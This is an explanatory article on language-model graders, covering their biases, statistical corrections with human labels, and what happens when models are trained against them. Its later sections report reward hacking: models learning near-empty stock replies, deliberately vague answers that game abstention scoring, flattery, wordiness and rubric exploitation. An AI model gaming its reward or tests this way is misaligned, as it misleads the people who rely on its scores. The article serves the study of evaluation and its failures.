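MT-Bench (2023) popularised using GPT-4 to grade chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with human experts about 85% of the time when ties were excluded. AlpacaEval (2023) compares each answer with a baseline model's answer to the same request and reports the share of wins. Its grader favoured long answers, so a 2024 version added a correction for length, similar in principle to Arena's style control.

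*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of model graders, cites a 2024 paper, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, which reported that "null models" could achieve high win rates. A null model gives the same reply to every question, so a high score from a model grader doesn't guarantee that the answers had any useful content.

### Agreement, position and repeatability

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench provides experts' preferences, JudgeBench provides labels for objective correctness, and RewardBench provides pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers measured agreement with these labels using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement much as Scott's π does.

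They also showed each pair in both orders. A grader without position bias would choose the first position half the time, so the researchers defined the bias as the distance from 50%. These are some of the results:

| Grader | κ on MT-Bench | κ on JudgeBench | Position bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 8.3 |
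| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.2 |

All 21 graders score similarly on MT-Bench but very differently on JudgeBench, where Llama 3.3 70B drops from 5th place to 20th. A grader that predicts people's preferences fairly well may therefore be bad at recognising which answer is correct.

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, but its κ was only 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, explains only part of the gap. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, 84.9% agreement would give a κ of (0.849 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the 84.9% excludes pairs that people called ties and κ appears to include them. If so, graders and experts usually agree about which answer is better when one clearly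 is, but often disagree about whether there is a clear difference.

Repeating a test doesn't reveal position bias, because a grader that always chose the first answer would give the same verdicts every time. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were almost identical across repeats, with a reliability of 0.992, even though it favoured one position 69% of the time.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. This doubles the number of comparisons and turns many close pairs into ties. Position also tends to matter more on difficult pairs. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, although the share was lower on JudgeBench for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, so the graders might do better in normal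 use.

### Length and other surface features

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the verdict (below 0.011 for every grader). They conclude that length bias has become much smaller since 2023, but they used only one grading prompt and warn against generalising. The result is a little puzzling because, if longer answers are often better, even an unbiased grader should choose them more often. The measure might therefore be incomplete.

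*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests 12 kinds of bias, including length, position and assertiveness, and finds that even strong graders such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are highly susceptible to several of them. That model is older than the best ones in Norman and colleagues' test, which may partly explain why their results are more reassuring.

Correcting for length can make a grader worse if length is a sign of quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between the length of summaries in one dataset and the scores people gave them. Correcting for length reduced the grader's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The method helped on another dataset, LLMBar, where the human labels did not reflect the grader's bias towards certain kinds of presentation. Evaluators therefore need human judgements to establish how length relates to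 quality on a particular task before they correct for it.

Telling graders to ignore presentation has a similar drawback. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) instructed graders to disregard citation formatting, source labels and the way answers displayed their evidence. This suppressed the bias but also made the graders less able to detect real differences in quality. A grader that called every pair a tie would have no bias, so Zhao and colleagues want evaluators to report the loss in ability to detect quality differences alongside the reduction in bias.

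### Questions the grader can't answer

Surface features matter less than whether the grader knows the right answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full solutions, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the three reached no consensus or most of them were unsure.

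Five of the six models then served as graders, each working with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The graders had also taken the test, so the researchers could separate the questions each grader had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table gives κ for pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Grader | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
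|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o graded well on questions it could answer and poorly on the rest. Giving it a human reference raised its agreement on the questions it couldn't answer from 0.30 to 0.83, so its poor grading came mainly from not knowing the answers, though those questions were presumably also harder. A small model with a reference could grade the same answers better than GPT-4o without one.

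The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' overall agreement was 0.69 when they were given human-written references and 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's answers, which people had verified. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference, and it was even lower, at 0.21, with references that people had edited to contain a subtle mistake. Wrong references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of those references were wrong or based on invalid reasoning.

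Models also approved their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models, which researchers call self-preference. The difference was especially large when the grader had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference. Self-preference can arise because a model repeats the same mistake when grading, even if it doesn't favor its own style.

These graders date from 2024, and newer ones can answer more questions. That may be why Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on JudgeBench. But evaluators need new benchmarks once models have mastered the old ones, and a hard enough test will again include questions the grader can't answer.

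### Graders that share a model's mistakes

If self-preference comes from shared mistakes, a grader should also favour other models that make the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of similarity called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It applies to multiple-choice questions and asks how much more often two models agree than their accuracy would lead one to expect:

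CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp)

The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the probability that the two models choose the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities. For one question, this is the sum over the options of *p*₁ × *p*₂. The researchers average it over all questions. The expected agreement for questions with *K* options is

*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*K* − 1)

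where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that two independent models are both right, and the second is the chance that they make the same mistake.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their choice. Independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 65.3% of questions. If both models are right on 72 questions and choose the same wrong option on 8, they agree on 80%, and CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than between independent models, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike CAPA, an older measure called error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

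Goel and colleagues asked 9 models to grade 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. The 39 models wrote free-form answers, which the graders marked right or wrong without a reference answer. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to calculate how similar the models were and how accurate they really were.

Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The grader therefore overestimated both models' accuracy and ranked them in the wrong order.

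Across all the models, the correlation between a grader's marks and CAPA averaged 0.84. Some of this reflects ability, because strong graders resemble strong models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. This adjustment may have missed some real differences in the quality of free answers, because multiple-choice accuracy measures that quality imperfectly. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher marks. To do that, they would need to make a model less similar to the grader without making it less capable.

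Choosing a grader from another company may not solve the problem. One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. This weakens the common remedy of letting several graders vote. If three graders each misjudge 10% of answers, the majority will be wrong on 2.8% of answers when their mistakes are independent, but on 10% when they all make the same mistakes.

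### How a grader can reverse a ranking

Graders don't have to be perfect to rank models correctly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment in which an answer key with random errors, right only 60% of the time, preserved the order of models on MMLU almost perfectly. Random errors affect every model in much the same way, so they largely cancel out in a comparison.

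Systematic grading errors can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. Suppose a grader marks a test of 100 true-or-false questions using its own answers as the key, and 80 of those answers are right. Model A answers those 80 questions correctly and 5 others. Model B answers the same 80 correctly and 15 others. The grader marks every answer that differs from its own as wrong, so a model loses a point for each question that it gets right and the grader gets wrong. A therefore receives 95 points and B receives 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

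Dorner and colleagues found less extreme distortions with real models. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, as the MMLU answer key, the order of the top ten models changed considerably. They show that, without further assumptions, even 99% agreement with the truth wouldn't guarantee the correct order of two models whose scores differ by less than two points.

### Correcting the grader with human labels

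One solution is to have people grade a small sample and use it to estimate the grader's bias. Let *s* be 1 if a person would mark an answer right and 0 otherwise, and let *g* be the grader's mark. The grader marks *N* answers alone, and both the grader and a person mark *n* others. The corrected estimate, known as prediction-powered inference, is

mean of *g* over the *N* answers + mean of (*s* − *g*) over the *n* answers

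Suppose the grader accepts 84% of 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers, it accepts 166 (83%) and a person accepts 158 (79%). The grader's acceptance rate is four points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 84 − 4 = 80%. On average, this correction removes the grader's bias, whatever its size or direction.

But the correction is itself uncertain, because it relies on only 200 answers. Suppose that the model's true accuracy is 80% and that the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Out of 100 typical answers, the counts are:

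| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 |

If the evaluator used only the 200 human labels, the standard error would be 2.8 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so in this case using the grader makes the result less precise.

A weighted average of the two estimates avoids this. The best weight for the corrected one is

*λ* = Cov(*s*, *g*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*g*)]

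where Cov and Var are the covariance and variance. In the example *λ* is 0.35, and the standard error falls to 2.7 points. The grader's 10,000 marks have improved the precision only slightly.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compares prediction-powered inference with a method called DSL on four datasets of short texts. On average, both gave better results than using a small number of expert labels alone. DSL did better overall but was less consistent across datasets.

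*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in the calculation how often the grader accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If an evaluator already knew that the grader in the example accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, they could infer from its overall acceptance rate of 84% that the tested model's accuracy is 80%, without any new labels. But these rates can change from one tested model to the next.

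### Why the saving stops at half

With unlimited marks from the grader, the best weighted estimate is as precise as one based on more human labels. The number of labels is in effect multiplied by

1/(1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between *s* and *g*. In the example *ρ*² is 0.107, so 200 labels are worth about 224. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if the answers are sampled at random, the marks are simply right or wrong, and nothing is known in advance about the grader's errors.

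They also prove that *ρ*² can't exceed ½ when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades. The reason is easiest to see from the four cells of the table, written as shares of all answers:

- *a*: right answers that the grader accepts
- *b*: right answers that it rejects
- *c*: wrong answers that it accepts
- *d*: wrong answers that it rejects

The tested model's accuracy is *a* + *b*, and the grader's accuracy is *a* + *d*. If the grader is no more accurate than the model, then *a* + *d* ≤ *a* + *b*, so *d* ≤ *b*. This means an answer the grader rejects is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

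The squared correlation is

*ρ*² = (*ad* − *bc*)² / [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

If the correlation is positive, the numerator is at most (*ad*)². In the denominator, *a* + *b* is at least *a*, *c* + *d* is at least *d*, and *a* + *c* is at least *a*. Therefore

*ρ*² ≤ *a*²*d*² / [*a* × *d* × *a* × (*b* + *d*)] = *d*/(*b* + *d*) ≤ ½

The last step follows from *d* ≤ *b*. A similar argument covers negative correlations if the grader is right at least half the time. Since 1/(1 − ½) = 2, the grader can at best double the value of each human label. An evaluator who would otherwise need 1,000 labels still needs at least 500, even with millions of marks from the grader.

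The limit holds however accurate the grader is. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 answers right, and the grader rejects both wrong answers and two right ones. The grader is also 98% accurate, and *ρ*² is 0.49, so each label counts almost double, which is close to the best case. A grader that accepted every answer would be 98% accurate too, but its marks would contain no information and so save no labels.

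In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the multiplier stayed below two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes or no improved the results. The multiplier then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B graded Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate, but not when it graded stronger models.

A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model can reduce the human work needed by at most a factor of four, and one that makes a tenth as many can reduce it by at most a factor of 20. Model graders can therefore save a lot of human work on weak models. They save much less on a new model that may be better than any available grader, and human experts are most expensive for such models.

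### When checking is easier than answering

The limit assumes that grading an answer is about as hard as producing it, but sometimes grading is much easier. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying. A grader may be able to confirm that a summary mentions a particular event even if it couldn't write a good summary.

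Giving the grader a correct reference answer has the same effect, as in the answer-matching experiments. The grader may then make far fewer errors than the tested model, and the factor of two no longer applies.

References still take human effort. The finance questions and solutions in *No Free Labels* took about an hour each to write and check, or roughly 160 hours in all. But a grader can then use the same references for any number of models, whereas people who grade without such help have to read every new answer.

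Other tasks are hard to check. A grader without web access can't verify someone's birthday unless it already knows the date. Finding a subtle gap in a proof may require as much insight as writing the proof, which may be why a model verifier gave credit to two flawed proofs at IMO 2026. A reference answer would also be little help in grading something like a travel blog post about Hawaii, which is one of the MT-Bench tasks.

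Legal answers are also hard to grade. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and a model grader's marks differed substantially from the human examiners'. Legal questions often require interpretation, so an answer can't always be checked against a stated rule.

All these corrections depend on human labels, which also contain errors. In *No Free Labels*, the three people who marked each answer unanimously called it correct or incorrect only 54% of the time, although the questions were meant to have clear answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that graders trained on human judgements inherit the biases and inconsistencies in those judgements. Dorner and colleagues' limit also applies to people, so if crowdworkers are less accurate than the model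 they grade, their labels can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

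## Training against a language-model grader

A grader's errors can do far more damage in training than in measurement. Suppose a grader marks 98% of ordinary answers correctly but accepts a blank reply 60% of the time. This flaw doesn't affect the scores of models that never leave a reply blank. In reinforcement learning, however, one of the model's many attempts may eventually be nearly blank. If the grader accepts that attempt and rejects the other seven in the group, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. The model then writes more such replies and the grader accepts most of them, so the flaw can come to determine most of the rewards.

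### Which errors a model finds

Training can reinforce a flawed kind of answer only if the model produces it and the grader accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = *N* × *p* × *f*

Here *N* is the number of attempts per training step, *p* is the share of attempts that have the flaw before training, and *f* is the share of flawed attempts that the grader accepts. With 256 attempts per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of attempts and is accepted 60% of the time produces about three rewarded attempts per step. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of attempts and is accepted 90% of the time produces about one. The model should exploit the first flaw sooner, even though the grader is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

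The researchers tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with seven different graders. The model rarely gave flawed answers on its own, so in most runs they first fine-tuned it on data that included 14 kinds of flawed answers. The model learned to exploit the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the grader accepted most often in only six.

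All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where a flawed attempt that the grader accepts is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. If the grader instead accepts six of eight attempts, each accepted attempt has an advantage of only +0.58.

A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. On hard problems, models exploited a grader with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related grader with 93.3% accuracy in only one. Without the flawed examples in fine-tuning, however, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps. The study therefore helps predict which flaw a model will exploit first, but not how common exploitation is in ordinary training.

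### When a higher score means worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured the overall damage several years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised language models for a proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model.

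They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell along these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

- *R* is the gold score, with the starting model's score set to 0.
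- *d* is the distance from the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed.
- *α* determines how much the gold score gains at first.
- *β* determines how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain.

For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the distance *d* is its square root. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* = *α*/2*β* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers increases the distance to 3.16 and lowers the gold score to 0.66, even though the chosen answers have higher proxy scores. In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

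The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. The gold scores came from a model, so the curves may not match human judgements exactly.

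*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula is not firmly established. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. A developer would need such a law to calculate how many extra comparisons are worth collecting.

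### Near-empty answers that pass

A reference answer makes a model grader much more accurate, as the answer-matching experiments showed, but a model trained against the grader can still learn to exploit it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run in which a model stopped solving problems and wrote only a stock phrase for introducing a solution, so its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these replies even though it had been given the reference answer.

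The researchers then tested a range of graders on ten near-empty replies, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase, to questions from five benchmarks. An accurate grader would reject them all. They also compared the graders' marks on 500 ordinary answers with human marks.

| Grader | Agreement with people on ordinary answers (κ) | Near-empty replies accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
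| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B's grades agreed well with people's, but it still accepted two-thirds of the near-empty replies. Checking it only on ordinary answers would not have revealed this.

To build the repaired grader, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers from earlier work and 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, labelled as wrong. A grader trained on the 160,000 answers alone accepted just 1.1% of the near-empty replies, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading. Adding the opening sentences reduced the worst-case acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

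### Answers that count as right or as abstentions

A model can also exploit the categories a grader uses to sort answers. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to say "I don't know" when they lack the answer, which requires a reward that distinguishes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. When a language model did all the sorting, the trained model began to give ambiguous answers, which the grader could count as right if they contained the correct fact and as abstentions if they didn't.

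Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right. Stating the guess plainly earns 2*p* − 1 on average. If the grader counts an ambiguous answer as right when the guess is right and as an abstention when the guess is wrong, an ambiguous answer earns *p* on average. This is more than the model would earn by stating the guess plainly or abstaining, unless *p* is exactly 0 or 1, so the model would do best by always being vague.

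The researchers responded by separating the checks. A program first looks for phrases such as "I don't know" and records an abstention if it finds one. Only the remaining answers go to the model grader, which marks them right or wrong. The researchers consider this separation crucial, but they report the problem as an observation and did not measure how much ambiguity the separation removed.

*KARL* also compares rewards in a way that Chen and colleagues' study of abstention did not. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions:

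| Reward in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy by 14 points but eliminated abstention, which is direct evidence that binary grading can teach a model to guess. Llama-3.1-8B also stopped abstaining, but it had rarely abstained before, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. A fixed penalty for errors made Qwen abstain on most questions. KARL rewards abstaining only if none of the model's eight attempts at a question is right. Its first stage of training also uses binary rewards for half of the questions, to keep the model from learning to abstain too early.

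### HealthBench and its physicians

Medical advice is hard to grade as right or wrong because it can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but confusing. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics instead. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each criterion carries up to 10 points or a penalty, TechRound reports, and GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets.

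HealthBench also includes physicians' own verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements on 29,511 cases, usually from two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Better-written conversations might therefore reduce some of the disagreement, but these problems explained only about 3% of its variation.

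GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. Its macro F1, which averages its scores for identifying met and unmet criteria, is 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-generated medical answers, repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707. A grader that called every criterion met would match 77% of the physicians' judgements but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

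This level of agreement is reasonable for measurement but less reassuring for training. Different physicians make different mistakes, but a single model grader may repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit that mistake.

### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, usually with a reference answer as a guide. In the simplest version, the reward is

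*r* = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

where *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and *wⱼ* is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria for avoiding a common error had a weight of 0.9. In another version, which did slightly better overall, the grader read the rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

To compare sources of rubrics, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

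| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main tests, so some of the gain could come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. Training on science rubrics also improved multiple-choice accuracy on GPQA Diamond, by up to a relative 7% compared with training on overall ratings. That result hardly depends on a model's grading, so it is better evidence that some of the gain is real.

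### Full marks for a worse answer

An answer can earn points without being good. In a hypothetical example, a user with high blood pressure asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache. A short answer explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and suggests paracetamol. A long answer makes both points and adds several paragraphs about headaches, but it also falsely claims that drinking plenty of water prevents the rise in blood pressure.

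| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Recommends asking a pharmacist or doctor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not recommend exceeding the maximum dose | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 10 |

The grader has applied every criterion correctly, yet training would encourage the long answer and discourage the short one. Adding a criterion worth five points for making no false claims about the medicines would reverse the order, with the short answer scoring 12 out of 15 and the long one 10. But the grader would have to recognise the false claim in the long answer, which is harder than checking whether an answer mentions paracetamol.

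### Retesting rubric-trained models

Gunjal and two other members of that team later helped test how well such gains hold up. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the trained model's answers.

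Before training, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical criteria matched the majority of the three-model panel 82.9% of the time, and it wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of cases. The researchers then checked the model being trained every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

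| Grader and subject | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These shares and the 10.3% have different denominators, and newly credited criteria probably include many borderline cases, so the rise during training is better evidence of exploitation than the high starting level. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

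Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the grader credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that gave a single warning sign where the rubric required two. In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer had only implied or left out. The rest were loose matches, such as a related idea accepted in place of the required one.

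On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader scored highest at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving, so its gain carried over to a different set of rubrics.

The improvement did not carry over to judgements made without a rubric. The panel compared answers from the model before and after its medical training with the strong grader. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

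The rubrics' design probably contributed. Their weight was 90.2% on criteria that reward an answer for including something and only 8.6% on criteria for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell slightly. HealthBench's rubrics have a similar though smaller imbalance, so a rising HealthBench score may not reveal the problem.

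These findings are limited because the retests used models as judges, whose judgements without a rubric may have their own biases, and because the researchers ran each configuration only once. They also did not test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would restore quality. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but this does not validate its overall preferences.

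### What the remedies achieve

The remedies with measured effects mostly change the grader:

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers | Near-empty replies accepted | 12.6% | 1.1% |
| Add 20,000 opening sentences labelled wrong | Near-empty replies accepted | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Let Qwen2.5-72B reason and take five votes | Near-empty replies accepted | 66.8% | 50.9% |
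| Let Qwen2.5-7B reason and take five votes | Near-empty replies accepted | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Hide the question from Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | Near-empty replies accepted | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| Hide the question from Qwen2.5-72B, general reasoning | Near-empty replies accepted | 62.3% | 50.1% |
| Replace GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | New credits that the whole panel rejected, late in training | 65% | at most 21% |

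Replacing the weak grader with a strong one has the best evidence, because Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect during training. It also reduced the loss of overall quality in medicine from 2.26 points to 0.95. The strong grader is substantially more expensive to run, which is one reason developers still use weak ones.

Blocking one flaw at a time is less promising. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one kind of flawed answer, the model exploited another kind in all four runs.

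Rule-based checks resist empty phrases and persuasive wording, but they also reject good answers. On VerifyBench, which tests graders that have a reference answer, Zhao and colleagues found that a rule-based program for mathematics graded 67% of answers correctly, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. Some answers were ordinary text, which the program wasn't designed to handle. ReVeL uses rules where they work and a model for the rest, which is a sensible compromise. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites research in which combining automatic checks for closed questions with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

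Less evidence supports varying or updating the grader. Taking several votes from the same model sometimes made the problem worse, and Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel of different models only for testing, not as a reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the tricks that models learn from rubric training. It names two ways to reduce these tricks, which are changing the rubrics during training and adding criteria that forbid unwanted content.

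Stopping training early can limit the damage without a better grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured the probability it gave those answers when it couldn't. This probability rises as the model learns to satisfy the rubric. It correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 training steps of when they did. The training grader's score didn't show when to stop, because it rose almost to the end, even in runs where the panel's score had already peaked.

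None of these experiments measured how much human grading during training would help. People can catch problems that automatic scores miss, as OpenAI's expert testers did when they sensed something wrong with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. They would need to grade new answers throughout training, because answers sampled at the beginning can't reveal the grader's flaws that the model hasn't yet learned to exploit.
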